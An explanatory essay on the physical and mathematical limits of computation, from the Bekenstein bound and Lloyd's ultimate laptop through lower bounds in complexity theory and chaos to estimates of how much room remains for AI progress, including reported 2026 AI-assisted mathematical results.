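The limit on memory came from a puzzle about black holes. If someone dropped a box of hot gas into a black hole, the gas's entropy would seem to vanish, in violation of the second law of thermodynamics. In 1972 Jacob Bekenstein, then a student at Princeton, proposed that the black hole itself has entropy, in proportion to the area of its horizon, the surface from which nothing returns. Stephen Hawking's work soon fixed the amount at

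S = kc³A/(4Għ),

where A is the area, G is the gravitational constant, k is Boltzmann's constant and ħ is h/2π. This comes to about 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre.

In 1981 Bekenstein used this formula to limit the entropy of ordinary objects. Imagine lowering a box of radius R and energy E as gently as possible to the horizon and letting it fall in. General relativity requires the horizon's area to grow by at least 8πGER/c⁴. By the formula, the black hole's entropy then rises by at least 2πkER/(ħc). If the box had contained more entropy than that, the total could have fallen. The box can therefore hold at most

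I = 2πER/(ħc ln 2)

bits. The gravitational constant has cancelled out, which suggests that the bound does not depend on gravity.

William Unruh and Robert Wald objected that radiation near the horizon would push the box upwards, and that this protects the second law even without Bekenstein's bound. In 2008 Horacio Casini proved a version of the bound from quantum theory and special relativity, without using black holes. Margolus gives a rough argument for such a limit. All the energy in a region of radius R could leave in time R/c, taking the information with it. Since energy limits the number of changes in that time, it also limits the number of bits that can leave. The resulting limit depends on energy and radius in the same way as Bekenstein's, but with a smaller constant.

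Only black holes are known to reach the bound. *The Physical Limits of Computing* describes a machine with a radius of one metre that stores as much as the bound allows. It would hold about 10³⁹ bits in each hydrogen atom's volume of space, but it would be a black hole with roughly the mass of Saturn.

Stable storage holds far less information. An atomic nucleus at normal temperatures can hold one bit in the direction of its spin. Choosing among the few hundred reasonably stable isotopes adds at most 8 bits, and the electrons add a few more. Excited nuclei could hold more information, but they decay and give off dangerous radiation.

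### The ultimate laptop

In 2000 Seth Lloyd of MIT applied these limits to an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, which he called the ultimate laptop. By E = mc², a kilogram is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Multiplying by 4/h gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. This is the limit for switching between two states, and it is half as high for a long sequence of different states.

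For memory, the Bekenstein bound would allow 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, but Lloyd made a tighter estimate by asking how much entropy a kilogram of energy can have in a litre. The calculation treats the energy as light bouncing around inside the box, which satisfies

E = π²V(kT)⁴/(15ħ³c³),

where V is the volume. The temperature T comes out at 590 million kelvins. The entropy of such light is 4E/(3T), and dividing by k ln 2 gives 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. Including other kinds of particle would raise the figure only slightly.

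If the ultimate laptop's energy were spread evenly over its memory, each bit could change about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ times per second. Each bit would change more than eight billion times in the third of a nanosecond that light takes to cross the ten-centimetre machine, so the laptop would have to be extremely parallel. Dividing the same energy among more processors makes each one slower but leaves the total number of operations per second unchanged.

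### What the laptop figure assumes

The calculation assumes that all the laptop's mass becomes energy used in the computation. Lloyd compares the result to a thermonuclear explosion or a small piece of the Big Bang. The calculation also assumes complete control over this matter, with every particle in exactly the state the program requires, even though it would all look like random heat to an outsider.

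The headline figure also leaves out errors and heat removal, which Lloyd's paper estimates separately. If the laptop radiated its errors away as light at its own temperature, it could remove only about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits per second. At full speed, it could therefore tolerate about one error in ten billion operations. Even then, it would take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output, and would replace all its energy in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd accepts that this points to running well below the maximum speed.

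A kilogram of ordinary matter contains about 10²⁵ nuclei, each of which could store a bit. The electrical forces between nuclei and electrons allow around 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second, in line with the limit for one electronvolt. The total is 10⁴⁰ operations per second, about ten orders of magnitude below the theoretical maximum. Getting data in and out would also be a problem. Reading even 10²³ bits one after another, at a trillion bits per second, would take more than 3,000 years.

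### Squeezing the laptop into a black hole

Small computers are better suited to serial work, and the smallest possible computer of a given mass is a black hole. A one-kilogram computer would become a black hole if compressed to a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, more than 500 billion times smaller than a proton's.

The speed limit stays at 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, because the energy is the same. The memory falls to 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about 5,000 terabytes. Black holes are the densest possible stores of information, but the Bekenstein bound is proportional to radius, and this radius is tiny. Each bit would change once in about 7 × 10⁻³⁵ seconds, roughly 4.5 times the time light would take to travel halfway round the horizon. A signal could therefore pass between any two bits before either changed again, so the machine would be almost completely serial.

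Black holes lose energy as Hawking radiation, and small ones do so quickly. Lloyd estimated that a one-kilogram black hole would last about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, long enough for about 10³² operations. To use it as a computer, someone would have to encode the problem in the matter that forms the hole and read the answer from its radiation. The answer would be readable only if the radiation preserves the information, as many physicists now believe it does.

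Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, recalculated these limits with error correction included and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. A black hole of mass M can perform a number of operations proportional to M⁴ in its lifetime, but the number of bits it can store is proportional only to M². A computer that corrects errors has to put the resulting disorder somewhere, and the hole's memory will overflow if it makes more than about (m/M)² errors per operation, where m is the Planck mass, 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ kilograms. For a one-kilogram hole, this limit is about one error in 2 × 10¹⁵ operations.

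Larger black holes last longer but have to be even more reliable. By the lifetime formula that Reilly and Lloyd use, a black hole would need a mass of about 300,000 tonnes to last 80 years, and it could make only about one error in 10³² operations. Its radiation would carry no information about the answer until half its lifetime had passed, and decoding that radiation might take impossibly long. Reilly and Lloyd conclude that programming a black hole may be physically intractable.

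### Why energy alone does not limit logical operations

*Ultimate physical limits to computation* treats each logical operation as a change to an orthogonal state. *Spacetime foam* (2008) does the same when it puts a computer's maximum speed at 4/h times the available energy. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) showed that this assumption does not follow from the theorem, because a quantum computer can carry out many operations while its overall state passes through only a few orthogonal states.

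Jordan's computer includes a clock with numbered positions. Moving forward one position applies one logic gate, and moving back undoes it. The clock starts in a quantum superposition, as a broad wave spread over many positions, whereas an ordinary clock would start at a single position.

1. Take a calculation with G gates, and add about 2G gates that do nothing before it and another 2G after it.
2. Start the clock as a wave spread over the first group of idle gates, so that none of the calculation has yet happened.
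3. Let the wave travel along the clock. It has to move roughly its own width before its state becomes orthogonal to the starting state, and by then it has moved past a number of gates proportional to G.
4. Read the result when the wave is over the last group of idle gates. In Jordan's example, the calculation is complete with a probability of at least 88 per cent.

The timing of each gate is very uncertain, but the gates still act in the right order. A broad wave also has very little energy. As the calculation gets longer in this design, gates per second fall as 1/G and the energy falls as 1/G², so operations per second per joule grow in proportion to G, without limit.

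Two other papers support the objection. Sinitsyn (2017), in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, gives an example in which one quantum bit beats the supposed limit by using non-orthogonal states. Cottrell and Montero (2017), in *Complexity Is Simple!*, point out that a suitable interaction could turn a starting state into any orthogonal state in the minimum time, however many gates a circuit would need to produce that state. Building such an interaction might be impossible in practice, and designing it might require knowing the answer beforehand, but the theorem does not exclude such an interaction.

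The same gap affects research on black holes. Some physicists have proposed that the complexity of a black hole's state, measured as the number of gates needed to produce it, grows at exactly the rate Lloyd's limit allows. *On the Time Dependence of Holographic Complexity* (2017) found that, by one proposed measure, the growth exceeded the limit in every case it examined. Cottrell and Montero see no contradiction, because the limit does not apply in their model of large black holes, where each gate barely changes the state.

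Operations in Jordan's design need little energy, but they can be arbitrarily fast only if the forces between the computer's parts become arbitrarily strong. Jordan leaves open whether a cap on those forces would restore a speed limit, and whether such a low-energy computer could withstand noise. Distance also limits speed, since a gate acting on two quantum bits cannot finish before a signal has passed between them. For bits spaced like atoms, about 0.2 nanometres apart, this takes at least 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) acknowledges that a realistic bound needs assumptions about information density and signal speed as well as energy.

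Margolus replied in 2021 that those extra assumptions restore the energy limit, at least for ordinary step-by-step computation. A fast computer needs small parts placed close together, so its signals must be confined to small regions. In quantum mechanics, confining a signal requires momentum, and therefore energy. Jordan's method spreads the signals along their paths, but they must still be narrow in the other two directions. The argument is plausible, but Margolus sketches it in two paragraphs and does not derive a new bound. Lloyd's figure remains a reasonable estimate for computers in which every step is a distinguishable change, but it is not a proven maximum for all computers.

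The theorem also does not show whether any useful machine could run at the maximum rate. *Quantum Frequential Computing* (2024) notes that a computer needs far more structure than a system that passes through orthogonal states, and offers a proof that general-purpose quantum computation can achieve such a rate. A limit on operations per second does not determine how long a problem takes, because a better algorithm, quantum or classical, may need far fewer operations.

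### Comparison with a present AI chip

An NVIDIA H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and a card carrying one weighs a little over a kilogram. If each operation involves a few hundred logic gates, the card performs roughly 10¹⁸ elementary operations per second. The table compares the card with Lloyd's computers.

| One kilogram of | Elementary operations per second | Bits of memory |
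|---|---|---|
| Present AI hardware | about 10¹⁸ | 6 × 10¹¹ |
| Ordinary matter with one bit per nucleus | about 10⁴⁰ | about 10²⁵ |
| Ultimate laptop, one litre | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 2.1 × 10³¹ |
| Black hole | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ |

The ultimate laptop is more than 32 orders of magnitude faster than the card, mostly because nearly all the card's energy is locked up in its mass. Reilly and Lloyd put the energy of one operation in a modern transistor at about 10⁻¹⁶ joules. If each operation lasts 10 picoseconds, about ten million are in progress at any moment, and together they use a billionth of a joule. The card's mass is equivalent to about 10²⁶ times as much energy. No known technology could release that energy and control it well enough to compute.

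The remaining factor of several million comes from slow switching. The Margolus-Levitin theorem would allow a system with 10⁻¹⁶ joules to change state in less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds. A transistor takes far longer because each operation moves many electrons through resistive material. Using so many electrons also makes the chip reliable and possible to manufacture.

If speed per kilogram doubled every two years, it would take more than 200 years to reach the ceiling, or more than 150 if the true ceiling were a billion times lower. Twenty years of doubling at that rate would multiply speed by only about a thousand, so even an error that large in the bound would not change a forecast for that period.

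## Problems no computer can solve, or solve quickly

The cleverer methods that Bremermann thought hard problems would need do not always exist. Mathematicians have proved that some problems take at least a certain number of steps by any method, and that others cannot be solved by any method.

### The halting problem

In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could take the text of any program and an input for it, and always correctly output whether that program would stop. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of a program P and uses H to check whether P would stop when given its own text. D loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it therefore runs forever if H outputs that it would stop, and stops if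 H outputs that it would not. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

The proof rules out a single method that works for every program, but people can still analyse particular programs. A program that counts down from ten obviously stops, and engineers have tools that prove the same of much longer programs. These tools usually look for a quantity, such as the number of items left to process, that falls at every step and cannot go below zero. If they find none, they return no answer.

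The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A computer with n bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states, so a program that receives no new input and runs for more than 2ⁿ steps must have repeated a state and will never stop. In principle, running such a program for that long shows whether it ever stops, but 300 bits already have more states than the observable universe has atoms, so the test is impractical for all but tiny memories.

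A single program can be as hard to analyse as any problem in mathematics. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias showed that the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is equivalent to an inequality about the divisors of each whole number. A short program can check the inequality for each number in turn and stop at the first failure. If the hypothesis is true, the program never stops, but running it could never prove this. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) recounts that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis, which came from work with AI at Anthropic and implies that the program runs forever.

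### Sorting by comparisons

A lower bound has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. For sorting, a simple count is enough. A list of n different items can start in any of n! orders, where n! is 1 × 2 × … × n, and a sorting program must respond differently to each. If it learns about the order only by comparing two items at a time, each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. Therefore

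2ᵏ ≥ n!, or k ≥ log₂(n!).

For five items, log₂ 120 is 6.9, so some lists need at least seven comparisons, and a known method never needs more. For 12 items the formula gives 29, but a computer search in 1965 showed that no method can guarantee fewer than 30. For a million items the bound is 18.5 million comparisons. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s that sorts each half of a list and then merges the two halves, needs at most 19.0 million.

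The bound doesn't apply to a program that can get information without comparing items. To sort a million people by age, a clerk can put each record on one of about 120 piles, one for each age, which takes a million steps and no comparisons.

### Searching with a quantum computer

Suppose one of N closed boxes contains a prize. Someone who opens them one by one needs about N/2 attempts on average. In 1996 Lov Grover of Bell Labs found a method by which a quantum computer needs about (π/4)√N steps, or 785 for a million boxes. The computer holds an amplitude for each box, a number whose square is the probability that a measurement will pick that box. All the amplitudes start at 1/√N. Each step tests the boxes in superposition and at first raises the amplitude of the right box by about 2/√N, so bringing that amplitude close to 1 takes a number of steps proportional to √N.

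Charles Bennett and three colleagues had already proved that no quantum method can do much better. Take any method that makes T tests, and compare its run when all the boxes are empty with its run when the prize is in box i. The prize only reverses the sign of one amplitude at each test, so test t can push the two runs apart by at most 2aᵢₜ, where aᵢₜ is the size of the amplitude on box i. To tell the runs apart with certainty, the total has to reach √2 for every box. Adding up over all N boxes gives

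√2 N ≤ 2 Σ aᵢₜ ≤ 2T√N.

The last step holds because the squares of the amplitudes at each test add up to at most 1, so the amplitudes add up to at most √N. T is therefore at least about 0.71√N, slightly less than Grover's method needs.

Searching all 2¹²⁸ keys of a common cipher would therefore take a quantum computer more than 10¹⁹ successive steps. At a billion steps per second, that is over 400 years. The bound applies only when the computer can get information in no other way than by testing boxes. If the boxes are in alphabetical order, even an ordinary computer can find one among a million in 20 attempts.

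### P versus NP

Many practical problems lie between sorting, which can provably be done quickly, and the halting problem, which is provably impossible to solve. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, describes the standard example, satisfiability. The problem is to set a group of switches so that they obey every rule on a list. Each rule specifies positions for three switches, and at least one of the three must be in its specified position. Checking a proposed setting is quick, but each extra switch doubles the number of possible settings. Problems in chip design, scheduling and cryptography can take this form.

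P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that a computer can translate any problem in NP into satisfiability in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for satisfiability would therefore give one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP.

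Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but at the start of December 2026 nobody had published a proof. In *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, Maier (2026) attributes this partly to three theorems that rule out whole families of proof techniques. For example, in 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay imagined giving every computer the same extra device, which answers certain questions in one step. They showed that P equals NP with some devices but not with others. An argument that would work no matter which device is added therefore cannot settle the question.

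In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time any algorithm needs to solve satisfiability grows exponentially with the size of the problem. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm, with a computer-checked proof, that refutes the hypothesis. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable. He and Paturi joined a group led by Ryan Williams of MIT that rewrote it before publication.

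The refutation does not make P equal to NP, because growth can be slower than exponential and still be far too fast. For example, a method that took 2^√n steps for n switches would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps for 10,000 switches. The new algorithm also has no practical use. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the settings in the refutation paper that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the switches and rules). No computer could store an input that large.

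The other result supports the view that P and NP differ. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant proposed in the 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a 2-by-2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n-by-n table, the permanent adds n! products, while the determinant adds half of those products and subtracts the other half. The minus signs make it possible to calculate the determinant in about n³ steps.

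The new theorem shows that no fixed power of n is enough steps to compute the permanent of an n × n matrix using only addition and multiplication. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's lower bound grows roughly as 2 to the power (log n)^(4/3), while the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps. The minimum number of steps could be anywhere in that very wide range.

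Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent when the Exponential Time Hypothesis failed. This theorem raised it to 96 per cent. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), he wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far".

Solving P versus NP would endanger encrypted data only if P turned out to equal NP and the proof gave a method fast enough to use. A proof that P ≠ NP would break no codes, so Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, overstate the risk when they warn that an AI solution would endanger everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets.

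### Why many hard problems are usually easy

A proof of P ≠ NP would mean that every polynomial-time method for satisfiability fails on some inputs, but the failures could be rare. When the rules are random, simple programs nearly always find a solution if there are fewer than about three rules per switch. The hardest puzzles cluster around 4.27 rules per switch, where puzzles change from almost always solvable to almost always impossible. If each rule names only two switches, every puzzle is easy. When one switch's setting doesn't satisfy a rule, the other switch must, so a program can follow the chain of forced settings until it ends or reaches a contradiction.

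Problems from industry are often easier than random ones of the same size. Engineers routinely use satisfiability programs to check chip designs with millions of variables. The programs can handle these designs because a real design consists of modules with few links between them, and the programs can reuse results about one part.

Cryptography needs problems that are hard for nearly every key, so even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that any code is secure. Nobody has ruled out that we live in the world Impagliazzo named Heuristica in 1995, where P ≠ NP but the typical cases of every NP problem are easy.

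### Integer multiplication in fewer than n log n steps

For most problems, computer scientists know a good method but have no proof that a better one is impossible. The best known method is a poor guide to the true limit, as multiplication has repeatedly shown. The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other, which takes about n² steps. Around 1960 Kolmogorov conjectured that this was the best possible, and within a week a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, found a method that takes about n^1.58 steps.

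Much faster methods use the Fourier transform. *What AI math is like* (2026) explains them using 1,234 × 5,678. Multiplying the digits and adding up the products that belong in the same column gives 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32. Carrying the tens from right to left turns these into 7,006,652. Finding the column totals is the slow part. A Fourier transform converts each number's digits into a form that the computer can multiply position by position, and a reverse transform then gives the totals.

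In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen came close to n log n steps in this way and conjectured that n log n was the limit. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached it in 2019. Most specialists expected no further improvement, as Harvey noted in October 2026, but no one had proved the conjecture. That month OpenAI published an AI-generated method that takes slightly fewer steps. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives its running time as n times log n to the power 0.999…, with about thirteen nines.

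Apart from constant factors, the saving is only a factor of (log n) to the power 10⁻¹³. For numbers with a trillion bits, where log₂ n is 40, this saves less than one step in a trillion. Halving the number of steps would require log n to reach 2 to the power of ten trillion. *What AI math is like* calls such algorithms "galactic" because their constant factors are so large that they are slower than older methods at every practical size. It adds that a better algorithm than this one is already known.

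### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n tables takes n multiplications for each of the n² entries, or n³ in all. In 1969 Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can themselves be tables, so a computer can cut a large table into quarters, use Strassen's method on them, and treat each quarter in the same way. Every halving of the size multiplies the number of products by seven, so the total is

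7^(log₂ n) = n^(log₂ 7) ≈ n^2.81.

The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power of n that the running time of any method for multiplying two n × n matrices can approach. It is at least 2, because the answer has n² entries. *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (Quanta Magazine, 2021) describes researchers' hope of reaching exactly 2. By 2024 they had lowered the upper bound to about 2.371, according to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The best lower bound, 2.5n², still allowed ω = 2, because a constant factor does not change the exponent. Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω = 2, although he saw no strong argument for it.

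The exponent is 9/4. OpenAI published a method that achieves it on 2 October 2026, and other researchers soon found other proofs. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the method for human readers. On 24 November OpenAI proved that no method can achieve a lower exponent, because multiplying two n-by-n tables takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted.

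With n = 10,000, this lower bound is half a billion multiplications, while the schoolbook method uses a trillion. With n = 2, the bound is 3, but the true minimum is 7. A bound with the right exponent can be well below the true minimum for a particular n.

The lower bound is proved by contradiction. Maier explains that a method faster than n^(9/4) would also make it possible to shrink certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. Repeated shrinking would eventually make these networks smaller than the minimum size established by a separate theorem, so the faster method cannot exist.

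The theorem applies to arithmetic programs. Filmus (2017), in *Fast matrix multiplication*, defines these as lists of instructions that each load an input or a constant, or add, subtract, multiply or divide two earlier results. Every instruction costs the same, and moving data costs nothing. (The computer-checked version leaves out division, which does not affect the exponent.)

A program that can also read the digits of a number is outside this model. To find 1 × 3 + 2 × 4, for instance, it can pack 1 and 2 into 201, and 3 and 4 into 304. The second and third digits of their product, 61,104, give the answer, 11, with one multiplication instead of two. If numbers of any length took the same time to multiply, this trick would reduce the total to about n² operations. Real computers take longer to multiply longer numbers, so the trick does not by itself get them past the bound.

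Maier expects no effect on practical computing. The theorem concerns the number of operations needed for very large tables, and the energy figures for chips show that moving the numbers often takes more energy than multiplying them.

### The Fourier transform

The Fourier transform converts N samples of a signal into the strengths of its frequencies. MRI scanners and mobile phones use it. Each of the N results is a weighted sum of all N samples, so the direct method takes about N² steps. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about N log N.

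In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that this is close to the minimum for linear circuits, under one condition. Each step, or gate, in such a circuit adds two earlier values after multiplying each by a constant, and Morgenstern required every constant to be between −1 and 1. Every value in the circuit is a weighted sum of the samples, so its weights form a row of N numbers. Any N of these rows make a table with a determinant. For the samples themselves the determinant is 1, and a new gate can at most double the largest determinant available. The rows of the Fourier transform have a determinant of size N^(N/2), so the circuit needs at least

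log₂ N^(N/2) = (N/2) log₂ N

gates.

OpenAI's other paper of 24 November 2026 removed the condition and proved that circuits with arbitrary constants need at least about N√(log N) gates, and that a number very close to this is enough. For large N this is fewer than Morgenstern's minimum, which still holds for circuits that obey his condition, so the new circuits must use constants larger than 1. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, notes that the constants may be huge or numerically delicate, which would magnify rounding errors on a real machine.

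For a million samples, log₂ N is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so even a perfect implementation would save a factor of only four or five, ignoring constant factors. An October result from OpenAI had saved far less. Cook wrote in *Faster Fourier Transform* (2026) that it beat the standard method "in some VERY theoretical sense".

### Chaos and the limits of prediction

Prediction can fail even when every calculation is fast. In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting states move apart exponentially. An initial error d grows to about d·e^(λt) after a time t, where λ measures how chaotic the system is. If a forecast is useful until its error reaches D, it lasts for

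t = (1/λ) ln(D/d).

Each further day of forecast therefore needs the starting measurements to be more precise by a constant factor, e^λ if time is in days.

The simplest example doubles a number between 0 and 1 at every step and drops any whole part. In binary, this moves all the digits one place to the left and deletes the first. Someone who knows the starting number to 50 binary digits knows 49 digits after one step and none after 50. Predicting each further step requires one more bit of information about the starting number, however powerful the computer is.

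The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across chaos in 1961, when he restarted a weather simulation from a printout that gave 0.506 instead of 0.506127. The new run soon bore no resemblance to the old one. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, forecasting one more day takes measurements 1.4 times as precise, and forecasting ten more days takes measurements 32 times as precise. The planets' orbits are chaotic too, but errors in them grow much more slowly, about tenfold every ten million years. Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989 that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would grow to 150 million kilometres, the Earth's distance from the Sun, in 100 million years.

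The weather may be harder to predict than the formula implies. In 1969 Lorenz pointed out that errors grow faster in small eddies than in large ones. In a standard model of turbulence, each time forecasters halve the size of the smallest eddies they can measure, they extend the forecast by only 63 per cent as much as the previous halving did. If the first halving adds five days, all the later ones together add less than nine. No improvement in measurement could then extend the forecast beyond a few weeks.

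These limits apply to a detailed forecast from a single set of measurements. Averages can remain predictable. A forecaster can be sure that July in London will be warmer than January without knowing the weather on any particular day. Someone who keeps measuring can correct the forecast before its errors grow. They may also be able to use the chaos to steer the system, because a small push now has a large effect later. In the 1980s NASA sent ISEE-3, a spacecraft with little fuel left, past the Moon five times on a path that small corrections could redirect, and in 1985 it flew through the tail of a comet.

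## How much room is left below the limits

Nobody knows how to build anything like the ultimate laptop, so a more useful estimate of the room for improvement counts only gains that engineers might conceivably achieve. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives such an estimate in terms of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Doubling the number of chips doubles effective compute, and so does halving the computation needed to reach a given level of ability.

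| Source of gain | Orders of magnitude | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 | Models could learn far more from each FLOP |
| Better chips | about 6 | Energy per operation could fall to the Landauer limit |
| More chips, on Earth | about 5 | AI could use a larger share of a much larger solar supply |
| More chips, in space | about 9 more | Collectors could capture the Sun's whole output |

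The gains multiply, so their orders of magnitude add up to 23 on Earth and 32 with all the Sun's energy. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, calls the essay a rough research note. The essay sets aside regulation and other human constraints, and the three parts are based on very different kinds of evidence.

### Software and human learning

The software estimate starts from the computation a person needs to grow up and become educated. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years. Forethought assumed that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train. If each of GPT-6's computations were as useful as one of a brain's, its training would be about 100,000 times less efficient than human learning.

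People are not ideal learners either. They spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them little. A brain also has about 10¹⁴ connections but only about 10⁹ seconds of experience by the age of 30. If the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter applied to brains, a smaller brain with more experience would learn more from the same computation. Brains also had to be made of living cells, and they evolved through a blind search. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated in 2025 that such factors leave room for another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. Adding the first five orders of magnitude gives a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

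OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, less than the 10²⁹ Forethought expected. With this figure, the essay's method gives a gap of three orders of magnitude with human learning, and the midpoint falls from 12 to 10. Better software may be one reason for the lower figure, in which case developers have already made some of the predicted gains.

The figure for the brain is also uncertain. Joe Carlsmith reviewed the evidence for Open Philanthropy in 2020 and considered anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible, so the lifetime total could be 100 times higher or lower. The comparison also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain's starting structure over hundreds of millions of years. But the human genome holds only about 6 billion bits, so evolution's contribution must be fairly compact.

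The weakest part of the estimate is the 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond the brain. Davidson and Houlden asked people how much each factor might contribute. The highest guesses add up to 14 orders of magnitude, which the pair cut to 10 because some of the gains may overlap.

Measured gains are much smaller. The computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by about two orders of magnitude in three years, and similar studies have not reliably found much larger gains. These studies may understate progress, because GPT-2's training run was small and left less computation to save. A better test would be to train a model with today's methods and GPT-2's computing budget, then measure how capable it is.

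No theorem caps the gains from better software. The information limits on learning bound how much data a learner needs, but not how many operations. The figure of 12 could therefore be wrong by several orders of magnitude in either direction.

### Chips and the Landauer limit

Physics provides much firmer numbers for chips. At the Landauer limit, one joule is enough for 3.5 × 10²⁰ bit erasures at room temperature. An operation on two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit result, so it loses 8 bits if the computer discards the inputs. Forethought allows 10 erasures per operation, to cover a few intermediate results, and gets a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. It estimated that chips of the time achieved 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which leaves room for improvement by a factor of 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

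That figure for existing chips was somewhat high in early 2025, when the H100 reached about 3 × 10¹² FLOP per joule on 8-bit numbers, but it fits the chips of 2026. NVIDIA's datasheet for its new Rubin chip lists 17.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit FLOP per second and assumes 1,800 watts per chip in its comparisons, which gives 9.7 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. A complete data centre is less efficient because networks, other processors and cooling also use power. NVIDIA expects 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100-megawatt site to reach 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or 7 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. These are peak rates, and real programs achieve less.

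Much of the recent improvement in energy efficiency depends on using shorter numbers. From the H100 to Rubin, a gap of about four years, efficiency rose 3.4-fold for 8-bit numbers but only 1.6-fold for 16-bit ones. Rahman reports in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* a long-run trend of 40 per cent a year, which would have produced a 3.8-fold rise over the same period.

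The ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ is far above anything an ordinary circuit could reach. A simple 8-bit multiplier uses 64 AND gates to multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other, then adds up the results with about 56 adders, each made of several more gates. Nearly every gate produces a bit that the next calculation overwrites. With storage and control circuits included, 1,000 erasures per operation is a reasonable round number. If each erasure costs 50 kT, roughly what reliable bits need in ordinary circuits, the ceiling is

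1 / (1,000 × 50 kT) ≈ 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule.

This is about 500 times better than Rubin, so the room for improvement shrinks from 6.5 orders of magnitude to 2.7. Recovering the rest would take largely reversible circuits, which could in principle use fewer than 10 erasures per operation. For example, adding a × b to a running total of whole numbers destroys no information if the computer keeps a and b, because it can subtract a × b to recover the previous total.

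### The ceiling for present transistors

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, reached a similar figure for Epoch AI by studying the transistors and wires of ordinary silicon chips. (CMOS is the standard type of circuit.) They wrote the energy per operation as

E = QN + cℓNV²,

where Q is the energy lost each time a transistor switches, N is the number of switches per operation, c is the capacitance of a metre of wire, ℓ is the average length of wire charged per switch, and V is the supply voltage.

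| Quantity | Lowest plausible value | Highest plausible value |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules | 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Switches per 4-bit operation, N | 30 | 3,000 |
| Capacitance, c | 20 picofarads per metre | 200 picofarads per metre |
| Wire length, ℓ | 12.5 nanometres | 190 nanometres |
| Voltage, V | 0.1 volts | 0.6 volts |

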